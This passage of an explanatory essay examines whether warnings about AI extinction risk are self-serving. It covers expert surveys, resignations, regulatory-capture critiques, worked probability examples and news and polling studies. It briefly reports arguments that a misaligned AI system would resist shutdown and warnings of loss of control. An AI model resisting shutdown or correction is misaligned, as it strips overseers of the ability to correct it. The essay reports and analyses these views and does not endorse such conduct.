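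Grace's team had asked 2,778 researchers similar questions in 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One version of the extinction question went to 1,321 of them. Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. IFLScience quoted the team's summary that between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, put the risk at roughly 10 per cent or more. The 2024 result is therefore only a little higher than the one before.

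Critics suspect that worried researchers are more likely to fill in a survey like this. Grace answers them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which mostly concerns the 2023 survey. Her team wrote to about 20,000 authors, offered payment, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and got replies from 15 per cent. Among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median forecast was still 5 per cent. So campaigners did not produce the result. But people who have barely considered a question are not much of an authority on it, which means the check that makes the sample look better is also a reason to trust the forecasts less.

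Some researchers object to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read them and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine better than people at every task. Grace thinks that few people refuse for such reasons. She reports a more troubling result from other researchers, who first showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were almost a million times lower. Nobody seems to have repeated this, but it is a reason not to rely on the survey's exact figure. The survey is better evidence for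 the more modest claim that a great many AI researchers do not regard the danger as absurd.

A rival survey appears to contradict even that, but it asked a different question. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how the centre, at University College London, asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries "What worries you most about AI?" The centre concluded that existential risk was not what worried them most. Its team complained, Tech Brew (2025) reported, that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out a wide range of opinion in the field. The centre's open question measured which worries were most salient, whereas Grace asked for a probability, so a researcher could consistently tell the centre that she worries most about misinformation and tell Grace that there is a 10 per cent chance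 of catastrophe.

Neither survey establishes Alexander's claim that outsiders are just as concerned as company staff, which would require comparing the two groups. Grace made a rough comparison in 2023 and found a median of at least 5 per cent in both industry and academia. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found more of a split. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the people at frontier companies that it would lead to explosive growth. A hand-picked sample of 25 cannot settle the matter, but insiders may well be more worried than their colleagues at universities about explosive growth, which is central to the warnings of 2026.

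Alexander guesses that researchers have grown more concerned since 2024. A survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development gives some support for this. It was covered in a November news report, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026).

Academics have interests too, since a field that might decide the fate of humanity attracts more grants than a less consequential one. But they do not sell frontier models, and hardly any of them would benefit from a rule that kept new companies out of the market. The advertising and capture accounts therefore seem unable to explain their answers.

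### People who paid to speak

It is harder for sceptics to call the warnings self-serving when they come from people who left good jobs. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Alexander lists him among the experts with no affiliation to a major AI company, overlooking his time at Google. Hinton was in his seventies and already famous, so he gave up less than a younger scientist would have. Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance that AI kills everybody at about 80 per cent, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he believed this could cost him about $2 million in shares. Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares.

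Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei on OpenAI's safety team, left in 2021 to start a non-profit that works on alignment. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

If the warnings were a sales pitch, former employees would be best placed to expose it and would no longer have a reason to keep the secret. The ones Alexander names complained instead that their companies were taking the danger too lightly. But he chose whom to name, and an engineer who left because she found the talk of doom silly would probably not make the news. Nobody knows how many such engineers there are. People who resign in public also gain attention, admiration from others who share their fears, and sometimes a job at an organisation funded by the donors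 who pay for much of the field, though $2 million is a lot to risk for admiration.

### What the larger technology firms say

Most leaders of the biggest AI firms have played down fears of AI, though if fear were good for the business, they should have been the first to spread it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. But Microsoft's chief technology officer signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that humanity might at some point lose control of AI.

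The distraction hypothesis explains this record especially poorly. Parents, legislators and courts have accused Meta of more present harm than they have any frontier AI laboratory, yet Meta's head was for years among the least alarmed people in the industry. Chiang noticed the same thing in 2017.

In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, an early attempt to impose binding safety rules on the developers of the largest models. Their opposition complicates the charge of capture, though simple fear doesn't explain OpenAI's position either. Its leaders seem to have thought the danger was worth mentioning but found the law inconvenient.

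The people who dismiss the danger also have interests of their own. Huang sells the chips that companies use to train their models, and he would sell fewer if the race slowed. LeCun now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, and he is the only one of the three scientists often called the godfathers of AI who says he is not worried. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warning because of his shares should discount LeCun's reassurance about as much, for the same reason.

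### Tobacco in reverse

The best statement of the opposing case comes from AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decision-making. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, its head of journalism, Kayser-Bril (2026), starts with a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where cigarette executives discussed the evidence against smoking. They decided to call for more research rather than fight the findings directly. Other industries followed, and Meta and YouTube still argue this way in court when accused of designing addictive products. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies have found a new tactic, which is to draw attention away from documented harm by talking about much larger harm in the future.

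His main evidence is the timing. A US government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and others called for a moratorium, which none of the executives among them then observed. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction. In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated its words in a speech, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. He writes that within months she was pushing to weaken much of the Act. He adds that Musk had used a similar tactic before, when he promoted the hyperloop, an imaginary transport system, to derail a plan for high-speed trains in California.

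The von der Leyen episode deserves to be taken seriously, because she went from citing the extinction statement to speaking well of self-regulation in the same speech, which is what a lobbyist would want. But it does not show that anyone planned this. Kayser-Bril doubts that there was a secret meeting, and thinks it more likely that the executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. ChatGPT had also come out in November 2022, and a sudden jump in what AI could do would have alarmed sincere people at about the same time, in the spring of 2023. The supposed distraction did not stop the Act, which became law in 2024.

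One of his comparisons helps the other side. He points out that even the nuclear industry, which has real catastrophes to worry about, always played down the risk from its reactors. Companies that want to protect their profits do behave this way. An AI company that tells the public its product might kill them is doing something that cigarette makers and reactor builders never thought was in their interest. AI executives may have seen an advantage that those industries missed, but it seems at least as likely that some of them are scared.

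### A sincere man may still be the wrong one to write the rules

The regulatory capture explanation holds up better under these tests than the others because it doesn't depend on anyone lying. A company can believe in the danger and still prefer the remedy that suits it. Trent calls Anthropic's behaviour a closed loop, in which the company releases the most capable model it can, publishes reports on how dangerous such models are, and then demands audits that only a few laboratories can afford. He quotes David Sacks, who called it a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also notes that in February 2026 Anthropic changed its safety policy to drop a firm commitment to pause, on the grounds that careless rivals would take the lead if it slowed down alone.

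Some of Trent's evidence is weaker than it looks. He lists thresholds based on computing power among the rules that favour big firms, because Anthropic can easily afford a $100 million training run that would ruin a start-up. But a law that applies only above such a threshold wouldn't affect the start-up until it could afford to train at that scale. The rule would burden a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up, but not a small firm building on somebody else's model. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' July statement, contains no thresholds or licences.

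Other critics complain that the proposed rules are too weak. Six days after the essay appeared, Legum called Amodei's remedies "relatively toothless" and saw no sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models, though the company did delay one in November. Legum and Trent could both be right, because a rule can be easy for Anthropic to meet and expensive for others. A company that wrote its own rules would probably aim for that. The antitrust writer Matt Stoller argues in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026) that letting the people who build AI decide how they are governed is a more immediate danger than the machines.

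Karpf develops this idea most carefully, partly because he thinks Amodei means what he says, which he cannot believe of Altman or Musk. He argues that preparing a stock offering distorts a company's good intentions in predictable ways, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also doubts that evaluators embedded at Anthropic would stay independent. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would sit beside people with the same skills, in a company that advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Karpf expects that if evaluators earn that much, the money will come from people already invested in Anthropic, and that if they earn a fifth of it, they will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement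 to the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop a huge fraud.

This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on AI being dangerous. It is stronger if AI is dangerous, because inspectors who are beholden to the companies they inspect matter more when the product can do serious harm. The law that Amodei outlined in November would partly address the problem by making evaluators compulsory, but it would not change who pays them or where they hope to work next. Karpf would rather see existing agencies act, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could be far more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

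Alexander also has a reason to defend the good name of the AI companies that care most about alignment. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argues that if nobody can arrange a worldwide pause, those companies should be as far ahead as possible, so that they can use their lead for safety research just before the others catch up. Vitalik Buterin (2026) replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this is in practice the same plan as that of people who openly want America to dominate, because both amount to saying that we are the good guys and should therefore build the dangerous thing first. Buterin objects to sincere people developing AI at full speed, not to Alexander's belief in AI risk, since he has himself given large sums to groups that work on that risk.

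None of this weakens Alexander's argument about the dates, because he links to the record of the 2013 discussion and readers can check it whatever they think of his plans.

### Arguing against the person

Suppose a roofer who earns his living mending chimneys tells you that yours is about to fall. You could dismiss him with "you would say that." That is an *ad hominem* argument, one aimed at the speaker instead of at what he said, and it has no bearing on whether the chimney will fall.

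Textbooks used to treat such arguments simply as mistakes. The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote extensively about them, thought this was too strict. In his view, it is often reasonable to point out that a speaker is biased or has something to gain, because that affects how much to trust the speaker. The mistake is treating the bias as proof that the speaker is wrong.

A related mistake is the genetic fallacy, which means judging whether a belief is true only by its origin. Readers commit it if they think Lanier and Cegłowski refuted the warnings by tracing them to religious instinct.

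How much a speaker's self-interest matters depends on whether you have to take his word. A roofer's fee is a good reason to doubt him when he tells you the roof is cracked, but not once he has shown you the crack. Anyone can look for flaws in Amodei's argument that a system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist a shutdown, and the argument would be just as good if a rival had written it. But outsiders must partly take his word when he reports that AI has sped up since the summer, so it is fair to remember that he was about to sell shares.

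Most people have to take somebody's word about AI. In a 2001 paper, the American philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He suggested looking at the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their past predictions and their interests and biases. As evidence that interests matter, he cited a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. It found that 38 per cent of the analyses funded by non-profit organisations reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. A reader who knows those figures should trust a company's favourable analysis less, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that the drug does not work.

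### How far should a warning move you?

Arithmetic can make this more precise. If you put the chance of serious danger at 10 per cent before hearing from Ana Holt, the fictional head of an AI company, then out of 1,000 worlds that all look the same to you, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. All the numbers in this example are invented, and none is an estimate of the real danger or of any real person's honesty.

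Holt would gain from new rules, so she is quick to warn. She warns with probability 0.9 if there is danger and 0.6 if there is none. Of 1,000 equally likely worlds, suppose 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. She warns in 90 of the dangerous worlds and 540 of the safe ones, or 630 in all. If you hear her warning, the chance that your world is dangerous is therefore 90 divided by 630, or about 14 per cent.

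Now suppose the warning comes from an engineer who will lose her job and her shares by giving it. She warns with probability 0.5 if there is danger and 0.05 if there isn't. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 100 of them dangerous, she warns in 50 dangerous ones and 45 safe ones, so her warning raises the probability of danger from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent (50/95). A warning from a campaigner who would warn just as often either way leaves the probability at 10 per cent.

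| Who warns | Probability of warning if there is danger | Probability of warning if there is none | Your estimate of the danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt, who gains by it | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| The engineer, who loses by it | 0.5 | 0.05 | 53% |
| The campaigner, who would warn anyway | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10% |

Holt is more likely than the engineer to warn you of a real danger, but her warning is much weaker evidence of one. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the speaker is to warn when the danger is real than when it isn't.

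Suppose you believe the engineer, and then a journalist discovers that she had a book contract and would have resigned with a warning whatever she had seen. Her warning is now no better as evidence than the campaigner's, so your estimate should drop from 53 per cent back to 10. It should drop no further, because discrediting her removes only the support she gave and leaves whatever reasons you had before she spoke. To push the estimate below 10 per cent, a critic would need evidence about AI, or a speaker who warns more often when things are safe than when they are dangerous.

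The same calculation applies to reassurance. Say a chip maker would call the danger nonsense with probability 0.95 if it were real and 0.99 if it were not. If you started with a 10 per cent estimate that the danger is real, hearing him call it nonsense would lower that only to about 9.6 per cent, however well he understands chips.

The charge of ideology also affects the arithmetic. The engineer's sacrifice shows that she is sincere, but sincere people make mistakes, and people who share a creed may all make the same one. If she belongs to a movement that expected disaster before she saw a model, she might resign in many of the safe worlds too. If her probability of a false alarm rises from 0.05 to 0.3, her warning raises your estimate only to about 16 per cent, hardly more than Holt's does. So critics who want to discount Kokotajlo or Coxon would do better to argue that such people are too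 easily alarmed than that they are after money, but they would need evidence, such as a record of earlier false alarms.

Warnings from several people are stronger evidence than a warning from one, if each person reached their view independently. A second engineer with the same probabilities as the first, who reached her view on her own, would raise your confidence from 53 per cent to about 92 per cent. If she repeats whatever the first one says, she adds nothing. Goldman made this point about a guru with devoted followers. Once you have heard the guru, the number of followers who agree with him makes no difference. Real experts are usually only partly independent. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* work for a handful of companies and have mostly read the same papers, though many have also observed the models first-hand. Their signatures should count for a good deal more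 than one engineer's warning, but for far less than 1,171 independent warnings.

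## Whose views on AI danger does the press report?

Most people hear warnings about AI through the news, so how many independent voices they hear depends on whom reporters quote. The eight articles about the 2017 quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg were too few to show what the press usually does. To find out, researchers use content analysis, in which they sort many articles by fixed rules and count the results.

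### How to count the news

Studies of how the press covers AI vary in sample size. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek et al., 2026) analysed a small sample of 208 articles from three American newspapers. *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* (García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues, 2026) used all 2,705 articles containing the Spanish abbreviation for AI that six Spanish newspapers published in the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

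Researchers then code the material, which means putting each article or passage into a category. García-Orosa and her colleagues pulled out passages containing the word "risk" and recorded who or what was in danger and who was speaking. When one article reported Nick Bostrom's view that AI might become the greatest existential risk, ahead of climate change, they coded the thing at risk as "civilisation and humanity" and Bostrom as an academic. Other researchers code an article's frame, the angle from which it presents its subject, such as AI as a business opportunity or a threat.

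Deciding which sources count as industry takes judgement. The Star's *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*, a 2026 New York Times article that the Malaysian paper reprinted, quotes ten people. Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and Satya Nadella clearly belong under industry, but Bill Gates no longer runs Microsoft, and Mrinank Sharma was resigning from Anthropic. The number of industry sources is five if a coder includes both men and three if she includes neither. A high share of industry sources does not mean that the reporter took the industry's side, since the article is about the public's hostility to AI.

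Because coders judge such cases differently, two people often code the same material separately and measure how far they agree. The raw percentage can mislead when a topic is rare. If two coders each mark seven of 100 articles as being about extinction, but only two of those articles are the same, they still agree on 90 articles, mostly because there are 88 that neither marked. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is 1 minus the number of disagreements divided by the number expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement. These coders disagree on 10 articles and would have disagreed on about 13 if they had each marked seven at random, so their alpha is only a little over 0.2.

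In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) report an agreement score (alpha) of 0.97 between two people who sorted 1,060 short summaries of harm. But they used a language model to sort the rest of their nearly 48,000 summaries. When they tested the model on the original 1,060, it put about 15 per cent in an irrelevant category. García-Orosa's team instead settled doubtful passages by discussion, which produces one agreed answer but does not show how often the coders would have disagreed.

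### Who gets quoted

In 2018 J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60 per cent of the articles focused on industry products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry and 17 per cent from universities. Twelve per cent of the articles mentioned Musk, though not necessarily for his warnings about AI.

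Even the academics often had ties to industry. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) searched 114 news outlets for the names of the 150 most cited AI scholars in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. In each country, ten people received at least 70 per cent of the mentions, and more than half of the scholars had none. Scholars with industry ties made up 16 per cent of the sample and received about 65 per cent of the mentions, but only 18 per cent of the academic citations. These figures don't show that industry ties caused the attention, since, as Brennen and colleagues point out, companies may be hiring academics who are already well known.

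Industry's share was higher still in the New York Times after ChatGPT's release. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67 per cent of the people quoted in a sample of the newspaper's AI articles from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. Barakat's fuller report, *Selective Perspectives*, found that the newspaper covered Musk and Altman more than anyone else.

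In Spain, business accounted for only 21.5 per cent of the voices, but García-Orosa and colleagues counted journalists as voices too. The figures are easier to compare if journalists are left out.

| Study | What it counted | Industry | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, Britain, 2018 | Sources in AI news | 33% | 17% |
| Barakat, New York Times, 2024 | People quoted in AI news | 67% | Part of the other 33% |
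| García-Orosa and colleagues, Spain, 2022–23 | Voices on AI risk, without journalists | 30% | 22% |

On the same basis, politicians and regulators made up 36 per cent of the Spanish voices, more than industry, while ordinary users and charities together made up 12 per cent. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act that year, which gave politicians and regulators much to comment on. Company people may therefore dominate discussion of AI's dangers less than they dominate AI news in general, although the studies differ in country as well as topic.

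*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares coverage before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, a larger share of references to AI appeared in sentences with quotations or comments, people in leadership positions appeared more often, and the tone became more cautious and even alarmist. But the researchers did not record who made each statement, so their results cannot show whether the alarm came from the leaders.

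### How often extinction comes up

Critics disagree about whether the press writes too much about AI ending the world. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* complains that doomsday scenarios flooded the media, and cites a June 2023 Time magazine cover with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY". Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, acknowledges that some coverage is about killer robots but concludes from the research that most is positive and follows the industry's lead. Both could be right, since people remember an alarming magazine cover better than routine articles about new products.

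The largest count supports Nielsen. Allaham and colleagues collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 that reported some harm, half mentioned social harms such as lost jobs and political deception, and 7.24 per cent mentioned existential risks. That is about 1,180 articles, or fewer than 3 per cent of the whole collection. A language model sorted the articles, and that method is not precise enough to justify the second decimal place.

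The figure was much higher in Spain, where risks to civilisation and humanity made up 27.7 per cent of the risk statements that García-Orosa and her colleagues classified, more than any other category. But they searched for the word "risk", which a reporter is more likely to use about superintelligence than about a biased hiring program, and their category included disinformation campaigns and espionage as well as extinction. They also made an error in their counts for one newspaper, El Confidencial, listing 111 passages with the word "risk" but 282 about AI risk, when the second group should be part of the first. That newspaper supplied more than a quarter of the statements they classified, so the 27.7 per cent is a rough figure.

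*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) put a fifth of American articles about AI's harms under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a category that covers chatbots that don't work very well as well as loss of control of AI. Left-leaning American outlets tended to write about weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones tended to write about extinction and loss of control. Existential risk was also somewhat more common in right-leaning outlets in the 27-country collection, at 9.1 per cent against 6.8 per cent in left-leaning ones. Both samples end in October 2024, almost two years before Trump called the warnings a hoax, and the pattern may have changed since.

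These counts show that a danger was mentioned, but most don't show whether anyone explained it. García-Orosa and her colleagues note that a statement about risk can have at least six parts, including the source of the danger and how probable it is. They coded what was at risk, so a passage explaining why a system might resist a shutdown would get the same code as one that only reported Bostrom was worried.

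Other researchers give some idea of what newspapers offer instead of explaining how AI would cause harm. University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of an American, a Dutch and a Brazilian newspaper, all of which compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. These comparisons convey how bad the outcome might be without explaining how it would happen. Barakat quotes a New York Times sentence in which "civil society groups and academics warn" that debates over competition for technological leadership could hurt efforts to regulate AI's potential harms, such as lost jobs, disinformation and disrupted elections. Readers learn neither who gave the warning nor how any of the harms would come about.

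### One sentence, hundreds of names

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including more than 100 professors of AI. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; the climate campaigner Bill McKibben; and the musician Grimes.

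The New York Times headline attributed the warning to "industry leaders", the Washington Post's to "tech leaders" and Ars Technica's to "OpenAI execs". The Verge put "top AI researchers" ahead of the chief executives. These are a few well-known reports, not a systematic sample. A reader who saw only the first three headlines would not have known that any professor had signed.

The statement's form contributed to this. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence because more people would agree to it than to a long letter. A wide range of people did sign, but a sentence they could all agree to had no room for reasons. Reporters who wanted to explain why AI might cause extinction had to look elsewhere, and the main news on 30 May was who had signed.

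Once the coverage focused on executives, it was natural to ask about their motives. Three days later the Atlantic published "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy". A Spanish journalist suggested distraction as one possible explanation for such statements. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had already answered part of this by listing bias and misinformation among AI's urgent risks and saying societies could manage several risks at once. The suspicion was reasonable to raise about Altman, but it hardly applied to McKibben or most of the professors, who had no AI company to protect.

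García-Orosa and her colleagues go further than their evidence when they suggest that technology companies may be promoting the idea of existential risk for their own purposes. They found journalists and interviewees who suspected this, but counting such passages only measures how common the suspicion is in print, not whether it is true.

They also probably give the statement too much credit for changing the coverage. They link it to a rise in passages about risks to civilisation, from 25 in April to 31 in May, but it came out with two days of May left. González-Arias and López-García (2024), in *El tecnopesimismo en la prensa escrita española en el debate público*, studied 12 Spanish newspapers for the month ending on 23 May, before the statement appeared. In that coverage, the destruction of humanity was already the joint most common theme in passages about the ethics of AI, and the big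 technology companies were the leading voices.

### Why reporters call the same people

Journalism researchers use the term "news values" for the qualities that make editors think something is worth reporting. One is prominence. Readers recognize Musk's name in a headline and see at once why they might care. The British journalists whom Brennen and colleagues interviewed also had practical reasons for returning to familiar people. A new source takes time to find and may say nothing usable. One journalist said that when you find somebody who speaks well, "you kind of stick to them for maybe too long". Several had to meet web traffic targets, and some admitted to reusing quotations from other outlets, so a person who appears in one article is likely to appear in more.

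Conflict is another news value. Barakat found that New York Times articles often had heroes and villains, with Anthropic set against OpenAI or the United States against China. An executive's fear of his own product involves a conflict that a professor's worry does not.

Reporters also try to be fair by quoting both sides, which can mislead readers. Óscar Cordón, a professor of AI in Granada, told a Spanish newspaper that worrying about superintelligence was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. An article that quoted him alongside someone who is sure that everyone will die would look balanced, but neither would represent the median researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, who put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5 per cent.

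Editors have good reason to report what Altman and Amodei say about AI danger, despite the complaint that they chase celebrities. The two men decide what their companies build and when to release it, a power that even the world's most cited professor lacks, so it is news if they say they are afraid of it, even if they are wrong. People inside the companies also see new models before anyone else.

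This is a strong reason to ask Altman what OpenAI is going to do, but a weaker reason to ask him whether doing it is safe, because he has a large interest in the answer. Barakat found that the people the New York Times quoted as "experts" on what a technology could do were typically industry insiders, while it called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". On that question, a reporter would do better to treat the professor as the expert and the executive as an interested party. Magalhães wants a bigger change. He argues that journalists have served the interests of Big Tech by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should give more space to people who call for radical resistance to it. That is a political judgement about whom the public ought to hear, so counting sources could not prove it right or wrong.

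### From the page to the reader

Counting articles also cannot show whether seven per cent is too much coverage of extinction or too little, because that depends on whether Hinton is right about the danger. An article that few people opened counts as much as a front-page story. Allaham's team could download only about a quarter of the articles it identified for the 27-country study, largely because of paywalls and dead links, so its results lean towards free news.

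The main limit of content analysis is that it cannot show whether readers were persuaded. Someone who reads that "industry leaders" fear extinction may become frightened, decide that it is a sales pitch, or move on to another story. González Arias and López García (2024), in *Rethinking the relation between media and their audience*, found that newspapers in Belgium, France, Portugal and Spain presented different risks and voices, but cautioned that this did not directly reflect what people in those countries knew about the risks.

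Researchers have to question readers to learn about them. *The next media fueled moral technology panic* combines a content analysis of news about ChatGPT with a survey of the same people, repeated several times after the launch. Researchers can use such data to check whether people who saw more of the coverage later changed their opinion. They still have to account for people choosing what they read, since someone who has begun to worry about AI may start looking for articles about it.

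## How worried is the public, and how far does the answer depend on the question?

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Another 25 per cent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The poll appeared on 30 September, when Jacob Coxon's resignation had been in the news for three weeks.

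Other polls that month also found that the public was worried. The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

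Public First, a London firm, put the bluntest question to 2,064 American adults in an online poll for Politico from 13 to 15 September. It asked how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought humanity's destruction "almost certain", 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate.

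Someone could use these polls to argue that three-quarters of Americans fear extinction, or that about one in six expects it. Both figures are real, but they come from different poll questions.

### The general mood

Pollsters usually ask about AI in general. Pew Research Center (2026) asked people whether the growing use of AI in everyday life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52 per cent were more concerned and 9 per cent more excited.

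Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys from that year and found more pessimists than optimists in every one. In one, an Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults conducted from 9 to 13 October, 17 per cent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 per cent called it "extremely good".

The table compares Pew's result with figures from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a March survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone, while the others surveyed them mainly online.

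| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | What it asked | Negative | In between | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | 4–11 May | 3,270 | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March | 1,330 | Impact on the United States over the next 10 years | 42% | 32% | 17% |
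| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March | 1,397 | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 55% | Not offered | 34% |

### What a middle answer does

Gallup and Quinnipiac asked Americans nearly the same question less than two months apart, but Gallup found that 9 per cent thought AI does more good than harm, while Quinnipiac found 34 per cent. The main difference between the questions is that Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. A sudden change in opinion cannot explain the gap, because Quinnipiac got 34 per cent again in September.

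Suppose Gallup and Quinnipiac had polled the same 100 people. In Gallup's poll, 39 would choose harm, 52 the middle answer and 9 good. In Quinnipiac's, which has no middle answer, 55 would choose harm, 34 would choose good and 11 would give no opinion. Of the 52 people in the middle, then, 16 would have moved to harm, 25 to good and 11 to no opinion. The people in the middle lean towards optimism, if anything. Pessimists outnumber optimists by more than four to one in Gallup's survey, but only by about eight to five in Quinnipiac's.

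The middle answer may not explain the whole gap. Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives and Gallup about society, and people tend to view AI's effect on themselves more favourably. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 16 per cent expected a positive impact on society and 23 per cent a positive impact on their own lives. That seven-point difference is much smaller than the 25-point gap between Gallup and Quinnipiac. NBC News also got figures close to Quinnipiac's when it asked 1,000 registered voters to weigh AI's benefits against its drawbacks, with 57 per cent negative and 34 per cent positive (The Washington Times, 2026).

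Which figure is better depends on its purpose. Many people think AI does about as much good as harm, and a pollster who removes that answer makes them sound more decided than they are. But a voter choosing between two candidates has no middle answer either, so a politician may learn more from the forced choice.

Presentations of the results can easily leave out the middle group. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026) included a chart of the February survey that showed only the positive and negative answers. A note under the chart explained that it left out the people who answered "equally positive and negative", who made up between 23 and 32 per cent.

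Support for stopping AI development also depends on the question. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing development and continuing it, 48 per cent chose to pause and 31 per cent to continue. Quinnipiac offered four answers, and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Some people who chose a pause in the first poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if Public First had offered it.

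An average near the middle can hide strong opinions. The news site Axios and the polling firm CivicScience combine responses to six statements into an index from 0 to 100. In October 2026, after a survey of more than 7,300 adults, the index stood at 42, which looks only mildly negative. But the headline *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) described people who expected growth without jobs. Someone who is hopeful about the economy but frightened for her job can score near the middle even if she feels strongly about both.

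### Being concerned and expecting the worst

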